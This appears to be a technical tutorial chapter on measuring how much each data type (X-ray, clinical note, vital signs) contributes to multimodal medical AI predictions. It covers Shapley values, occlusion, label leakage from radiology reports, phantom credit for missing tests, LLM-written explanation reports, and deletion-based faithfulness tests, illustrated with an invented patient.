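A quicker method removes one modality at a time from the full input, which takes four runs. The score drops by 0.5 without the film, 1.5 without the note and 0.2 without the vital signs. These drops add up to 2.2, which is 1.0 less than the three modalities contribute together. The missing 1.0 comes from evidence that is in both the film and the note, so removing just one of them doesn't remove it.

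Each modality's share is its number divided by the row total. The last row of the next table uses the drop in probability instead of the drop in log-odds.

| Method | Film | Note | Vital signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 1.0 (31%) | 2.0 (63%) | 0.2 (6%) |
| Drop in score when removed | 0.5 (23%) | 1.5 (68%) | 0.2 (9%) |
| Drop in probability when removed | 10 points (21%) | 34 points (71%) | 4 points (8%) |

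The film's share is 31% by the Shapley method and 23% by removal, and both figures are correct. The Shapley share divides the credit for the whole rise from 12% to 77%, treating the film and the note alike by averaging over the order in which they are added. Removal measures what the film added for someone who already had the note and the vital signs, as the doctor did in this case. The most useful way to report this to the doctor is that the film raised the probability of edema from 67% to 77%. For a developer who wants to know whether the model can read films at all, the relevant measure is the effect of the film alone, which raises the score by 1.5.

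Shapley shares suit comparisons between patients or models, because the underlying values always add up to the full change in the score. *Feature Importance to Explain Multimodal Prediction Models* describes a model that predicts death after hip-fracture surgery from X-rays, patient data, and vital signs and drugs recorded during the operation. The paper uses Shapley values to estimate each modality's relative contribution, for single patients and overall.

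Shares also leave out the direction and absolute size of the contributions. In the earlier table for pneumonia, the film contributed +0.9, the note +0.1 and the temperature −0.6. Ignoring the signs, the temperature has a 38% share, even though it counted against pneumonia. The shares would also add up to 100% if all three modalities together moved the score by only 0.1.

### Occlusion: hiding a modality piece by piece

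Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are you looking at?*, hide each modality in pieces instead of all at once. They call this occlusion-based modality contribution, and it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the complete input and store its outputs for all classes.
2. Hide one piece of one modality, such as an image patch, a word or a table entry, and record the absolute change in each output.
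3. Repeat for every piece of that modality and add up the changes.
4. Average the totals over all patients, and add up the classes.
5. Divide each modality's total by the total for all modalities.

Modality i's contribution is m_i = d_i / Σ_j d_j, where d_i is the average total change from step 4. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights or depend on whether the predictions are correct.

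Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that if the hidden pieces are too small, no single one changes the output much, and the method underestimates the image's contribution. For the invented patient, hiding the whole film lowers the edema score by 0.5. Suppose hiding the lower half of either lung lowers it by only 0.1, because the haze on the other side remains, and hiding any other piece has no effect. The film's total is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, and its share falls from 23% to 11%. For head and neck scans, Gapp and colleagues had to use masks half as long as the scan in each direction to cover enough of the tumor.

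They trained four models on the same 3,677 chest films with report text. The models differed in their image and text encoders.

| Image encoder and text encoder | Image : text | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet and a small network | 0.59 : 0.41 | 0.892 |
| Vision transformer and a small network | 0.02 : 0.98 | 0.904 |
| ResNet and LLaMA II | 0.18 : 0.82 | 0.927 |
| Vision transformer and LLaMA II | 0.13 : 0.87 | 0.966 |

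The first two models perform about equally well, yet one relies mostly on the image and the other almost entirely on the text, a difference that can't be seen from the AUROC. An analyst therefore can't apply one model's modality share to another model, even if both were trained on the same patients.

Sometimes a model stops using a modality altogether, which researchers call unimodal collapse. On the head and neck data, one of Gapp and colleagues' models had a share of 0.00 for the scan and 1.00 for the clinical table. It ranked patients by time to relapse less well than a scan-only model with the same type of image encoder (0.605 against 0.678, where 0.5 is chance).

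*Multimodal Deep Learning for Phyllodes Tumor Classification from Ultrasound and Clinical Data* (Abir, Daly and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler method in the last row of the shares table. Its model separates benign phyllodes tumors, which are rare breast growths, from borderline and malignant ones. For each case, the researchers set the ultrasound features and the clinical features to zero separately, recorded how much the predicted probability of malignancy changed each time, and divided each change by the sum of the two. Ultrasound's share averaged 63% and clinical data's 37%.

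This split does not measure accuracy. The clinical data alone reached an AUROC of 0.785, the ultrasound alone 0.892 and the two together 0.943, and none of these figures can be worked out from the 63% and 37% shares. The evidence is also thin, with 81 patients, only 16 of whom had a borderline or malignant tumor. Zero is a doubtful substitute for clinical values such as age or tumor size, so part of the 37% may come from how the model responds to the zeros.

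A modality's measured contribution also depends on which data are counted as part of it. Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, found that leaving MRI scans out of training changed their model's AUROC for diagnosis by only 0.002. This does not show that MRI is useless for the task, because only 219 of the 2,649 participants had scans in the dataset, and for most of the others the clinical table contained brain volumes already measured from MRI. Hiding those volumes in a sample of participants lowered the AUROC by about 0.10. Imaging's share would therefore be very different if the volumes were counted as MRI rather than as tabular data.

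### Overlap and interaction

The missing 1.0 in the removal method is an interaction between the film and the note. To calculate it, the analyst takes the score with both, subtracts the score with each one alone and adds back the score with neither:

1.0 − (−0.5) − 0.5 + (−2.0) = −1.0

The difference is again −1.0 when the model is also given the vital signs: 1.2 − (−0.3) − 0.7 + (−1.8). The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over all combinations of the other inputs, so here it is −1.0. Both pairs that include the vital signs have an interaction of zero.

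An interaction can be negative because two inputs repeat each other or because they conflict. The sign alone doesn't distinguish these, but the inputs' separate scores do. Here the film and the note each raise the edema score when shown alone, so they partly repeat each other, as one would expect from an enlarged heart on the film and the words "known heart failure" in the note.

*MSCR (2026)* defines a modality's main effect as its Shapley value minus its interactions with the other modalities. If the film and the note each take half of the −1.0 overlap, the film's main effect is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the note's is 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. The explanation then consists of 1.5 for the film, 2.5 for the note, 0.2 for the vital signs and −1.0 for the overlap, which still add up to 3.2. These four numbers would be hard to recover from a single share.

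Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) introduced InterSHAP in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. It turns such numbers into the percentage of a model's output that comes from interactions. In absolute values, the invented patient's overlap is 1.0 out of a total of 5.2, or 19%. DIME's figure for the same patient was −0.2, but the two numbers aren't comparable because DIME measures the interaction against an average over other patients' films and notes.

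*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the interaction between each image patch and each word, which could show, for instance, whether "heart failure" overlaps with the heart's outline or with the haze. The program draws random combinations of patches and words. For each patch-word pair missing from a combination, it runs the model with both added, with each added alone and with neither. With 49 patches and 128 combinations, one explanation took 70 seconds on a laptop. The paper's formula contains an extra factor of one half, which would turn the −1.0 above into −0.5, but its sampling procedure leaves the factor out. Anyone comparing interaction values from different programs should first check whether each program includes this factor.

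One of their tests used a model that diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from a photograph of the face and a question. When the model correctly diagnosed Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the question had positive interactions with the area between the eyebrows, the eyes and the groove above the lip, where signs of the syndrome appear. When it misdiagnosed another patient with the same syndrome, the interactions around the eyes and mouth were mostly negative. But negative interactions don't prove that an answer is wrong. They also dominated when the model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" about an everyday photograph of a white dog and a brown dog.

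In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) leave overlap out of the shares. They split the information that two modalities carry about the model's output into four parts: what only the first carries, what only the second carries, what both carry, and what emerges only from the combination. A modality's share is its unique part divided by the sum of the two unique parts. They object to measures based on lost accuracy because a drop doesn't show whether a modality was informative by itself or only together with the other. However, their own share is undefined when the output depends only on the combination. For example, if the output is 1 exactly when two yes/no inputs differ, neither input has any unique information, so the unique parts sum to zero.

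### Agarwal's three requirements

A heatmap for the image and a separate set of highlighted words for the note don't show how much each kind of data contributed to the prediction. Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on such pairs, and sets three requirements for an explanation of a multimodal model.

The first is modality influence. The analyst replaces modality m with neutral filler and measures how far the output moves (Δf) and how far the explanation for that modality moves (ΔE). There must be constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0 such that, for every input,

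ΔE ≥ α·Δf − β

Replacing the invented patient's note with the placeholder from the eight runs moves the score by 1.5. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the explanation for the note would have to change by at least 0.65. Agarwal intends the rule to catch exaggerated explanations as well, but the inequality sets only a minimum change. If the model ignores the film, blanking it leaves the score unchanged (Δf = 0), so a bright heatmap that vanishes when the film is blank still satisfies the inequality. The rule would also need an upper limit to catch that case.

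Agarwal also wants to know how removing one modality changes the explanation for another. In the eight-score table, the film's Shapley value is 1.0 with the note available and rises to 1.5 if the analyst removes the note and recalculates with the two remaining modalities.

The second requirement, synergistic faithfulness, is met if keeping only the highlighted parts of a modality leaves the output almost unchanged and removing only those parts changes it a lot. The removal test is hard to pass when modalities contain overlapping evidence. Removing the whole film lowers the output by only 0.5 because the note still supplies much of the same evidence, so even a correct heatmap would fail a strict threshold.

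The third is unified stability. The explanation for the note should barely change when the note is reworded without changing its meaning or when the film is altered slightly. In Agarwal's example, a slightly altered photograph of a dog beside a bicycle produced the same caption as the original, but the ranking of the concepts behind the caption changed, with "memes" rising above "puppy".

These are proposals in a position paper, and Agarwal doesn't score existing methods against them. Users also choose the constants, so two analysts can judge the same explanation differently.

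### When the note takes almost all the weight

LEMON's edema case is an extreme example of text dominating an explanation. In the surrogate that Qin and colleagues fitted, the word "edema" had a weight of 29.66, followed by "followup" at 0.18 and "pulmonary" at 0.14. These weights are useful only in comparison with each other, because the model's probability of 97.7% corresponds to a log-odds score of only 3.7.

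Across the 24 predictions that Qin and colleagues checked against radiologists' markings, the image contributed 68% on average, the text 26% and the vital signs 6%. Only three of the 24 were for edema, too few for them to report separately. The selection probably also favored the image, because it included only findings that a radiologist had marked on the film with high certainty.

Qin and colleagues read the edema case as a sign that LEMON works, because the note mentioned the finding directly and the explanation credited the note. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether it was reasonable for the model to rely on that mention.

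The words "followup", "pulmonary" and "edema" suggest that a doctor ordered the film to check on previously diagnosed edema. A patient who had edema yesterday may well have it today, so the word is evidence. But a result of 97.7% that repeats what the doctor typed doesn't help the doctor, because a follow-up film is supposed to show whether the edema has cleared.

The model might also respond to the word "edema" regardless of what the sentence means. "Evaluate for edema" is a request to check for it, and "no history of edema" counts against it. The analyst can replace the original phrase with each of these and see whether the score changes as it should. Another test is to keep the note and swap in a normal film. If the score stays near 97%, the model would have reported edema even if the lungs were clear.

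A third possibility is that the word predicts the label better than it predicts the disease. Experiments on the model alone cannot reveal this, because every test of the explanation would correctly confirm that the model uses the word. The analyst has to look at where the labels came from.

### How labels from reports make text look like evidence

A radiology report usually has an indication, written before anyone reads the film, followed by findings and an impression, which the radiologist writes after reading it. Datasets with hundreds of thousands of films rarely have a separate diagnosis for each, so researchers run a program over the findings and impression and use its output as the label. If the model is then given text from the same sections, its input includes the answer it is supposed to predict.

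In *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, Shahid and Iqbal (2026) measured how much this matters. They took 15,000 chest examinations with two images each and used the program CheXbert to label five findings, including edema, from the findings and impression sections of the reports. Then they trained models on different inputs.

| Inputs | AUROC, averaged over five findings |
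| --- | --- |
| One image | 0.643 |
| Two images | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 |
| Findings and impression | 0.979 |

The AUROC in the last row is far higher than in the others because the labels came from the report text. Deleting the names of the five findings from the report, along with synonyms and descriptive phrases, lowered the AUROC only to 0.973. Radiologists also describe where something is, how severe it is and whether it has changed since the previous film, and that is enough to work out the label. Adding the two images to the full report lowered the AUROC to 0.953.

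In Gapp and colleagues' chest models, text accounted for up to 98% of the contribution. Even after they removed the label words from the reports, text alone scored 0.941, compared with 0.629 to 0.677 for images alone. In one example report, the words with the most influence, averaged over all the classes, were "no" and "acute", which read like a radiologist's conclusion. A large part of the text's share may therefore come from the radiologist's own reading of the image.

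The indication is a harder case because it is written before the image is taken. In Shahid and Iqbal's test, it gave better predictions than two images, and deleting the names of the findings left its AUROC almost unchanged (0.749 before, 0.749 to 0.750 after). Only seven indications in the test set mentioned edema or pleural effusion as present or past conditions, so the model wasn't simply matching words. Shahid and Iqbal suggest that it uses context, since a patient sent for follow-up of heart failure is more likely to have edema even if nobody writes the word.

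The comparison probably overstates the indication's contribution. The image encoder had learned from everyday photographs and the researchers didn't adapt it to X-rays, while the text encoder had learned from clinical notes. CaMCheX reached 0.837 from one film, though on different data and findings. Shahid and Iqbal also say that their experiments don't isolate what the indication adds beyond a second image.

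Labels taken from radiology reports can inflate the measured contribution of even a genuine indication (the stated reason for the exam) if it influenced the radiologist's wording, as may have happened with CaMCheX's data. A radiologist might describe the same faint haze as "mild edema" after reading "known heart failure" and as "possible pneumonia" after reading "fever and cough".

To separate this effect from real medical information, researchers could have radiologists label a sample of films without seeing the indication, then compare how much the note improves predictions of these labels and of the original ones. If the gain is much smaller for the blind labels, the note was partly predicting the wording. Not all of the difference is bias, though, because knowing the history helps a radiologist read a faint haze correctly.

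### Checking what existed at the time of the decision

The plainer kind of leakage, where an input didn't exist yet when the doctor needed the prediction, is easier to find. The analyst writes down the time of the decision and lists when each item entered the record. For the invented patient, the list might look like this:

| Time | Entry in the record | Allowed as input? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:05 | Nurse records vital signs | Yes |
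| 14:15 | Doctor orders the film and writes the indication | Yes |
| 14:40 | Film reaches the system | Yes |
| 14:50 | Doctor has to choose a treatment | Time of the decision |
| 15:00 | Nurse gives a diuretic | No, it follows from the decision |
| 15:30 | Radiologist signs the findings and impression | No |
| 16:00 | Nurse records new vital signs | No |
| Six days later | Hospital records the discharge diagnosis | No |

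The diuretic is the entry people are most likely to miss. It looks like ordinary patient data, and it predicts edema very well because a doctor had already decided the patient had edema. The 16:00 vital signs can also end up in the model's inputs if the database keeps only the latest values.

The analyst then deletes everything after 14:50, rebuilds the model's inputs from what is left and runs the model again. The score should still be 1.2. If it isn't, one of the inputs used data from after 14:50, and any credit the explanation gave to that input is no use to the doctor.

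Otapo and colleagues built this test into their Alzheimer's study, where patients return for many visits. For 60 random participants in each trained model's data, they deleted all later visits, recalculated every input and required the values to stay identical. They did the same with the model's outputs for 40 participants, allowing a difference of at most 0.001. They filled gaps only with earlier measurements and kept each participant's visits together in either the training or the validation data.

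Otapo and colleagues listed forbidden inputs for each task because they didn't think timing alone was enough to decide which inputs to allow. Doctors use memory tests to diagnose dementia, so a model that diagnoses dementia from those tests is partly repeating the definition, even though the tests came first. The diagnosis part of their model is therefore never given cognitive test scores. The part that forecasts later decline may use them, because the scores are already known at that point and the outcome isn't.

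The same list is also worth making for the training data. A model trained on finished radiology reports will depend on text that is not available for any patient at 14:50.

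## Explaining a prediction when a test is missing

Suppose nobody took the example patient's temperature. The model still needs a value in that field, so the software fills in a substitute, and an attribution method may attribute part of the prediction to it. The explanation then presents a temperature that nobody measured as evidence about the patient.

### How models handle absent data

Developers have several ways to deal with a gap:

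- Mean filling (mean imputation) inserts the average of the training patients.
- Multiple imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other data, several times with some randomness. The model runs on each version, and the software averages the results.
- A learned placeholder is a set of numbers that stands for "missing". The model learns to use it in training, while developers hide modalities at random.
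- A transformer can also leave the missing modality out and process a shorter input.
- A missingness indicator is an extra input that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. Developers usually combine it with mean filling.

The indicator is useful because tests are often missing for a reason. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) gives the example of a general practitioner who doesn't measure a patient's cholesterol because the patient's risk of heart disease seems low. The missing result then predicts a good outcome. In simulated data, a model with an indicator reached an AUROC of 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model using data with no missing values, because the decision to test depended partly on a risk factor that neither model received. When Groenwold made the gaps random, the indicator model's AUROC fell to 0.541. Performance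 could drop in the same way in a hospital if doctors changed their testing habits after learning what the model uses.

An explanation that gives credit to a missing test is not always wrong, because the model may have used the fact that nobody ordered the test. But the explanation shouldn't present this as a test result.

### Why a substitute gets credit

In the earlier table, the patient's temperature of 36.8 °C lowered the pneumonia score by 0.6 compared with the training average. If nobody takes her temperature and the software fills in that average, her score is −0.2 instead of −0.8, and her predicted probability of pneumonia is 45% instead of 31%.

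When a missing temperature is filled in, the credit an attribution method gives it depends on the reference, the value the method substitutes to mask it. If the filled-in value and the reference are both the training average, masking changes nothing, so the credit is zero even if the model relies heavily on temperature.

Another common reference is a background sample of real patients. The method inserts each of their temperatures in turn and averages the scores. Suppose four in five of these patients had a temperature of 36.8 °C and one in five had 39.5 °C, for an average of 37.3 °C. Compared with the score at 37.3 °C, the model's pneumonia score is 0.6 lower at 36.8 °C and 1.5 higher at 39.5 °C. The average over the sample is

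0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.18

so filling in 37.3 °C gives a score 0.18 above the reference. The explanation reports that temperature raised the pneumonia score by 0.18, although nobody measured it.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* that a missing value filled in with the mean gets zero credit in a linear regression with one input. This is because a linear model's average score equals its score at the average input. Neural networks aren't linear, so the two usually differ.

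Credit for data that nobody observed is called phantom attribution. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* measures it as a share of the total:

phantom share = Σ_missing |φ_k| / Σ_all |φ_k|

Here φ_k is the Shapley value of modality k. The same formula works for single fields. If the film contributes 0.9 to the patient's pneumonia score, the note 0.1 and the filled-in temperature 0.18, the phantom share is 0.18/1.18, or 15%. If the reference were the training average, the phantom share would be 0%.

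Using a more sophisticated method to fill in missing values doesn't necessarily make Shapley values more accurate. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, simulated hospitals that each lacked different measurements and estimated Shapley values for the whole population. Filling gaps with the mean produced almost the same bias as predicting each missing value from the other data. Vo and colleagues found that the imputation method with the most accurate predictions did not always give the most accurate Shapley values.

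Some models can handle missing values without filling them in, but explanations can still attribute part of a prediction to a missing value. Vo and colleagues trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on housing data with 40% of the values removed at random. Missing incomes had Shapley values as high as about 1.6, even though their absence carried no information.

### Phantom attribution in a dementia model

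Firuz Kamalov's dementia study used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. The model had to predict which of them would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months, and 91 did. All 307 had complete data in six modalities: MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid, a genetic risk marker, cognitive tests and demographics. Kamalov hid the first four, which are costly or not routine, in all 15 combinations, and kept the other two visible because any doctor can get them.

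Kamalov trained the same small transformer with each of the five ways of handling missing data and calculated exact Shapley values for the six modalities on the probability scale. In the study plan, the reference was an input with every modality set to its training average. A planned check replaced this reference with a background sample of training participants.

| Handling of missing tests | AUROC with tests missing | Phantom share, average as reference | Phantom share, background sample |
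| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean filling | 0.881 | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Missingness indicator | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Learned placeholder | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Modality left out | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |

Under the planned reference, mean filling would have seemed to solve the problem completely, because its phantom share is 0.0% by construction, as described above. The share was no longer zero when the reference changed. Kamalov therefore recommends the background sample as the default reference and says that a phantom share can't be interpreted unless the reference is stated.

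According to one passage in the method section, a masked modality also takes whatever substitute the strategy uses. The phantom share would then be zero for every strategy, because a missing modality would have the same value masked or unmasked. The figures in the table fit the other description, in which the training average is the reference.

With the background sample, the phantom share rose from 5–10% with one test missing to 28–45% with all four missing. A doctor who had only cognitive tests and demographics could therefore receive an explanation that gave nearly half of the credit to tests the patient never had. Of the missing tests, amyloid PET received the most credit. This problem did not show up in the AUROC, which was about the same for all five strategies.

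Kamalov had expected missing tests to get little or no credit with the placeholder and the shorter input. They got more than that, possibly because the model can infer part of a missing result from the other tests. This is easiest to see with multiple imputation. If a patient has poor memory scores, the imputation may fill in a high amyloid level, and the explanation then credits PET with evidence that came from the memory test.

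Kamalov suggests that some of the credit may reflect real information in the fact that a test is missing, and says that the data can't separate this from credit for made-up values. But the models learned from people with complete records, so no gap in the training data resulted from a doctor's decision. Such information probably explains little of the phantom share in this study, though it could matter more in a model trained on ordinary hospital records.

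### Language models that describe attributions

Some systems give a table of attributions to a language model, which writes a short explanation for the doctor. *NEURON* (2026) describes one such system and reports that its written explanations scored 0.79 on a measure of how easily people can make sense of them, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values alone.

Kamalov studied how missing tests affect such text. Four language models wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of the participants, covering every combination of missing tests. Three were small open-weight models (anyone can download them) from the Qwen2.5 family, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models worked under four sets of instructions. In the strictest, software checked each report's claims and returned any that failed, with the reason, for up to three rounds of revision.

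The table shows how often the reports mentioned that a test was missing, and how often they were right about whether getting it would change the prediction. Kamalov counted a prediction as changed if restoring the real result moved the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points.

| Instructions | Missing test mentioned, open-weight | Missing test mentioned, Sonnet 5.5 | Advice correct, open-weight | Advice correct, Sonnet 5.5 |
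| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributions and a list of the observed tests | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named as well | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Template with claims checked | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests was enough to make the open-weight models mention most of them. It also reduced how often they cited a missing test as evidence, from 2.1% to 0.1% of the claims that named a modality.

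Advice about the next test was much worse, because the attribution table doesn't contain the information needed for it. Over all the instructions, the open-weight models wrote in 71% of their statements that the missing test would change the assessment. Across all the statements, including the other 29%, restoring the test changed the prediction in only 26% of cases. Always answering "no change" would therefore have been right about 74% of the time, which is better than the 69% they achieved after checking. (Vision-language models that describe their own predictions tend to err the other way. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, found that they underestimated the effect of restoring a missing input in 78 of 80 settings.)

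The 99.9% for Sonnet 5.5 also needs careful interpretation, because the checking software had the real result of the missing test. Kamalov had only hidden that result, so the software could check how it affected the prediction. A hospital doesn't have the result, but it can run the prediction model with several plausible results and give the language model the outcomes. Kamalov recommends either rerunning the prediction model to produce the advice or leaving the advice out.

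Checking did not fix statements about direction, such as whether a finding raised or lowered the risk. In the open-weight reports, 86% to 88% of these statements were correct, whatever the instructions. In a sample of the reports, a language model judge found 8,615 such claims, while the checking software had found only 120 claims about direction or ranking. Sonnet 5.5 made two direction errors in 4,228 claims. The judge's accuracy is less certain than these counts suggest, because it was measured against 24 reports that one of the judge models had annotated and a single physician had confirmed.

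A more thorough check can catch direction errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a written explanation, then used simple rules to compare these with the SHAP table. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two rounds of revision, explanations with an error fell from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100. That count comes from the same checker, so it leaves out any errors the checker missed. The check also treats the SHAP table as correct, so a faithful description of a phantom attribution would pass.

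Reports from open-weight models were more likely to cite a missing test as evidence when the table had a higher phantom share. Raising that share from 0% to 100% would multiply the odds by 2.03, so going from 12% to 23%, the difference between the best and worst strategies, would raise them by only about 8%. Each additional missing test had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.37.

In 3.0% of their reports on patients with complete data, the open-weight models wrongly stated that a test was unavailable. This was most common when they were instructed to name missing tests, and it never happened with the template, which has a field where the model can write "none".

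### CERD

In *CERD*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a generator to estimate each missing modality from the patient's other data. Their model then adds a learned marker to every modality, showing whether it is observed or generated, and combines the modalities in a transformer.

Several small classifiers make separate predictions from the result, one using all the modalities and the others using a single modality or a pair. Each prediction is weighted by how strongly it favors one diagnosis and how reliable its inputs are. An observed modality has a reliability of 1, and the model estimates a value between 0 and 1 for a generated one. A pair's reliability is the square root of the product of its two modalities' reliabilities, so an observed film paired with generated vital signs of reliability 0.36 has a reliability of 0.6. The weighted predictions add up to the final probability, and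 each classifier's contribution is split equally among the modalities it uses.

Wan and colleagues tested this by hiding one modality at a time for people with complete data. On a dataset for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, the contribution of genetics fell from 27.5% when observed to 16.8% when generated. Every other modality's contribution also fell, but none reached zero, so CERD reduces phantom attribution to missing modalities without removing it. Each modality's share also reflects information from the others, because the transformer exchanges information between modalities before the single-modality classifiers use them. The generated genetic data can contain only what the generator inferred from the other data.

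Removing the markers and reliability scores lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts each diagnosis equally, by 0.6 to 0.8 points, less than the variation between training runs. They are mainly useful because they let the explanation list generated data separately.

### Checking what happens to the prediction

A low phantom share doesn't mean the prediction is safe to use without the test. In *Loud or Silent?*, Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) describe a way to check this on past patients whose outcomes are known. In their example, a model estimates what share of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat, using an ultrasound scan and an electrocardiogram (ECG). A value of 40% or less puts the patient in a category of heart failure with its own treatment.

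They call an error critical if it puts the patient on the wrong side of that threshold, and imprecise if the estimate is inaccurate but the category is right. When removing a modality causes a critical error, they call the error loud if the estimate is close to the threshold, where a doctor might look again, and silent if the estimate is far from it.

For the invented patient, removing the note lowers the edema score from 1.2 to −0.3, which lowers the predicted probability from 77% to 43%. If she does have edema and the doctor treats at 50% or above, this is a critical error, but a fairly easy one to notice because 43% is close to the threshold. A drop to 5% would have given no such sign of a mistake.

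On simulated data, removing the ultrasound raised the average error about three times as much as removing the ECG (5.5 points against 1.8), but about the same proportion of the resulting critical errors were silent (31% and 32%). An analyst therefore can't use a modality's importance to judge how noticeable errors will be when it is missing. On 245 real cases, the average error rose from 10.3 to 18.6 points without the ultrasound, but Bui and colleagues have not yet sorted the real errors into loud and silent. They also trained the model only on complete data and removed a modality by setting its features to zero, so part of the increase may be a reaction to the zeros.

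### Reporting an explanation with missing tests

1. List which data existed at the time of the decision, which were missing and, if known, why.
2. State how the model fills gaps and which reference the attributions use. A background sample avoids the false zero of mean filling.
3. Report the phantom share. Put the credit for a missing test on its own line, with a label such as "temperature not taken". Deleting the line would leave contributions that no longer add up to the score.
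4. Run the model with several plausible results for the missing test and report how far the prediction moves. The plausible results should suit this patient, since a value that clashes with the rest of the record may give a meaningless score.
5. If a language model writes the text, give it the results of step 4 and a template with a field for missing tests. Check the direction of every claim against the attributions.

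For the invented patient, the report would give a 45% probability of pneumonia, with contributions of 0.9 from the film and 0.1 from the note. A separate line would show 0.18 for the missing temperature. The report would also show that a reading of 36.8 °C would lower the probability to 31% and one of 39.5 °C would raise it to 79%, so the doctor should take her temperature before deciding on antibiotics.

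## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Most tests of faithfulness involve hiding the evidence that an explanation ranks highest, or hiding everything else, then rerunning the model and checking whether the score changes as the explanation implies. For example, if the doctor's note contributed the most to the invented patient's edema score, hiding the note should lower that score more than hiding the X-ray or the vital signs.

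Checking that the contributions add up to the model's score is a much weaker test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods guaranteeing a correct total pass it automatically. Kernel SHAP forces the total to match, so it would pass even when run with far too few masks.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the analyst hides the units one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop over all N steps:

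AOPC = (1/N) Σ_i [ s(x) − s(x without the first i units) ]

The eight scores from the modality runs are enough to test two rankings of the invented patient's data. With all her data visible, her edema score is 1.2.

| Drop in score after hiding | Order: note, film, vital signs | Order: film, note, vital signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One modality | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Two modalities | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| All three | 3.2 | 3.2 |
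| AOPC (mean) | 2.57 | 2.23 |

The first ranking is more faithful. The rankings differ only at the first step, because after two steps the note and the film are hidden under either ranking.

An AOPC needs a baseline, because hiding units in a random order also lowers the model's score eventually. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of models that read scanned documents, and subtracts the AOPC of a random order. For the invented patient, the average AOPC over all six possible orders is 1.91, so the first ranking beats chance by 0.66 and the second by 0.32. When the units are patches, words and measurements, the analyst ranks them all together and hides a small batch at each step, such as the 1% used in *DocXEval*.

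In an insertion test, the analyst starts with everything hidden and restores the highest-ranked units first, so the score should rise quickly. Restoring the note first gives rises of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.2 (mean 2.9), and restoring the film first gives 1.5, 3.0 and 3.2 (mean 2.57). *RISE* (2018) proposed deletion and insertion tests for images and reported the area under the probability curve, where a smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one is better for insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from a black one. It also notes that insertion favors spread-out maps.

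Deletion tests the order of the units but not the size of their contributions. Shapley values gave the note 2.0 and the film 1.0, and the simpler removal method gave them 1.5 and 0.5. Both methods rank the note first, the film second and the vital signs third, so both score 2.57.

AOPC also depends on the model, which matters when a hospital compares explanations from two products. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two formulas that each compute a weighted sum of four yes/no inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first formula and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. In both cases the weights are the correct explanation, yet the AOPC is 0.75 for the first formula and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input. The best achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model they tested and 0.8 for another, so a score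 of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

Edin and colleagues find the highest and lowest AOPC that any order can achieve and rescale the score to run from 0 to 1 between them. The invented patient's six orders have AOPCs from 1.37 to 2.57, so the first ranking scores 1 and the film-first ranking 0.72. Trying every order is impractical with more than about a dozen units, so they use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. In their experiments, rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it seldom changed the ranking of explanation methods for one model. An analyst choosing only between LIME and SHAP for one model can usually skip the rescaling.

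### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations name a few pieces of evidence without ranking everything. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language datasets in which people marked the supporting text, introduced two measures for these. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's prediction when the analyst hides the named evidence, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the analyst hides everything else, so lower is better. For the invented patient's 77%:

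| Evidence named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Note | 34 points | 15 points |
| Film | 10 points | 39 points |
| Note and film | 63 points | 4 points |

An explanation that names more evidence usually scores better on both measures, so only explanations of the same length can be compared fairly. Researchers often average the scores over several lengths. Some, including Edin and colleagues, compute sufficiency by deleting units, starting with the lowest-ranked.

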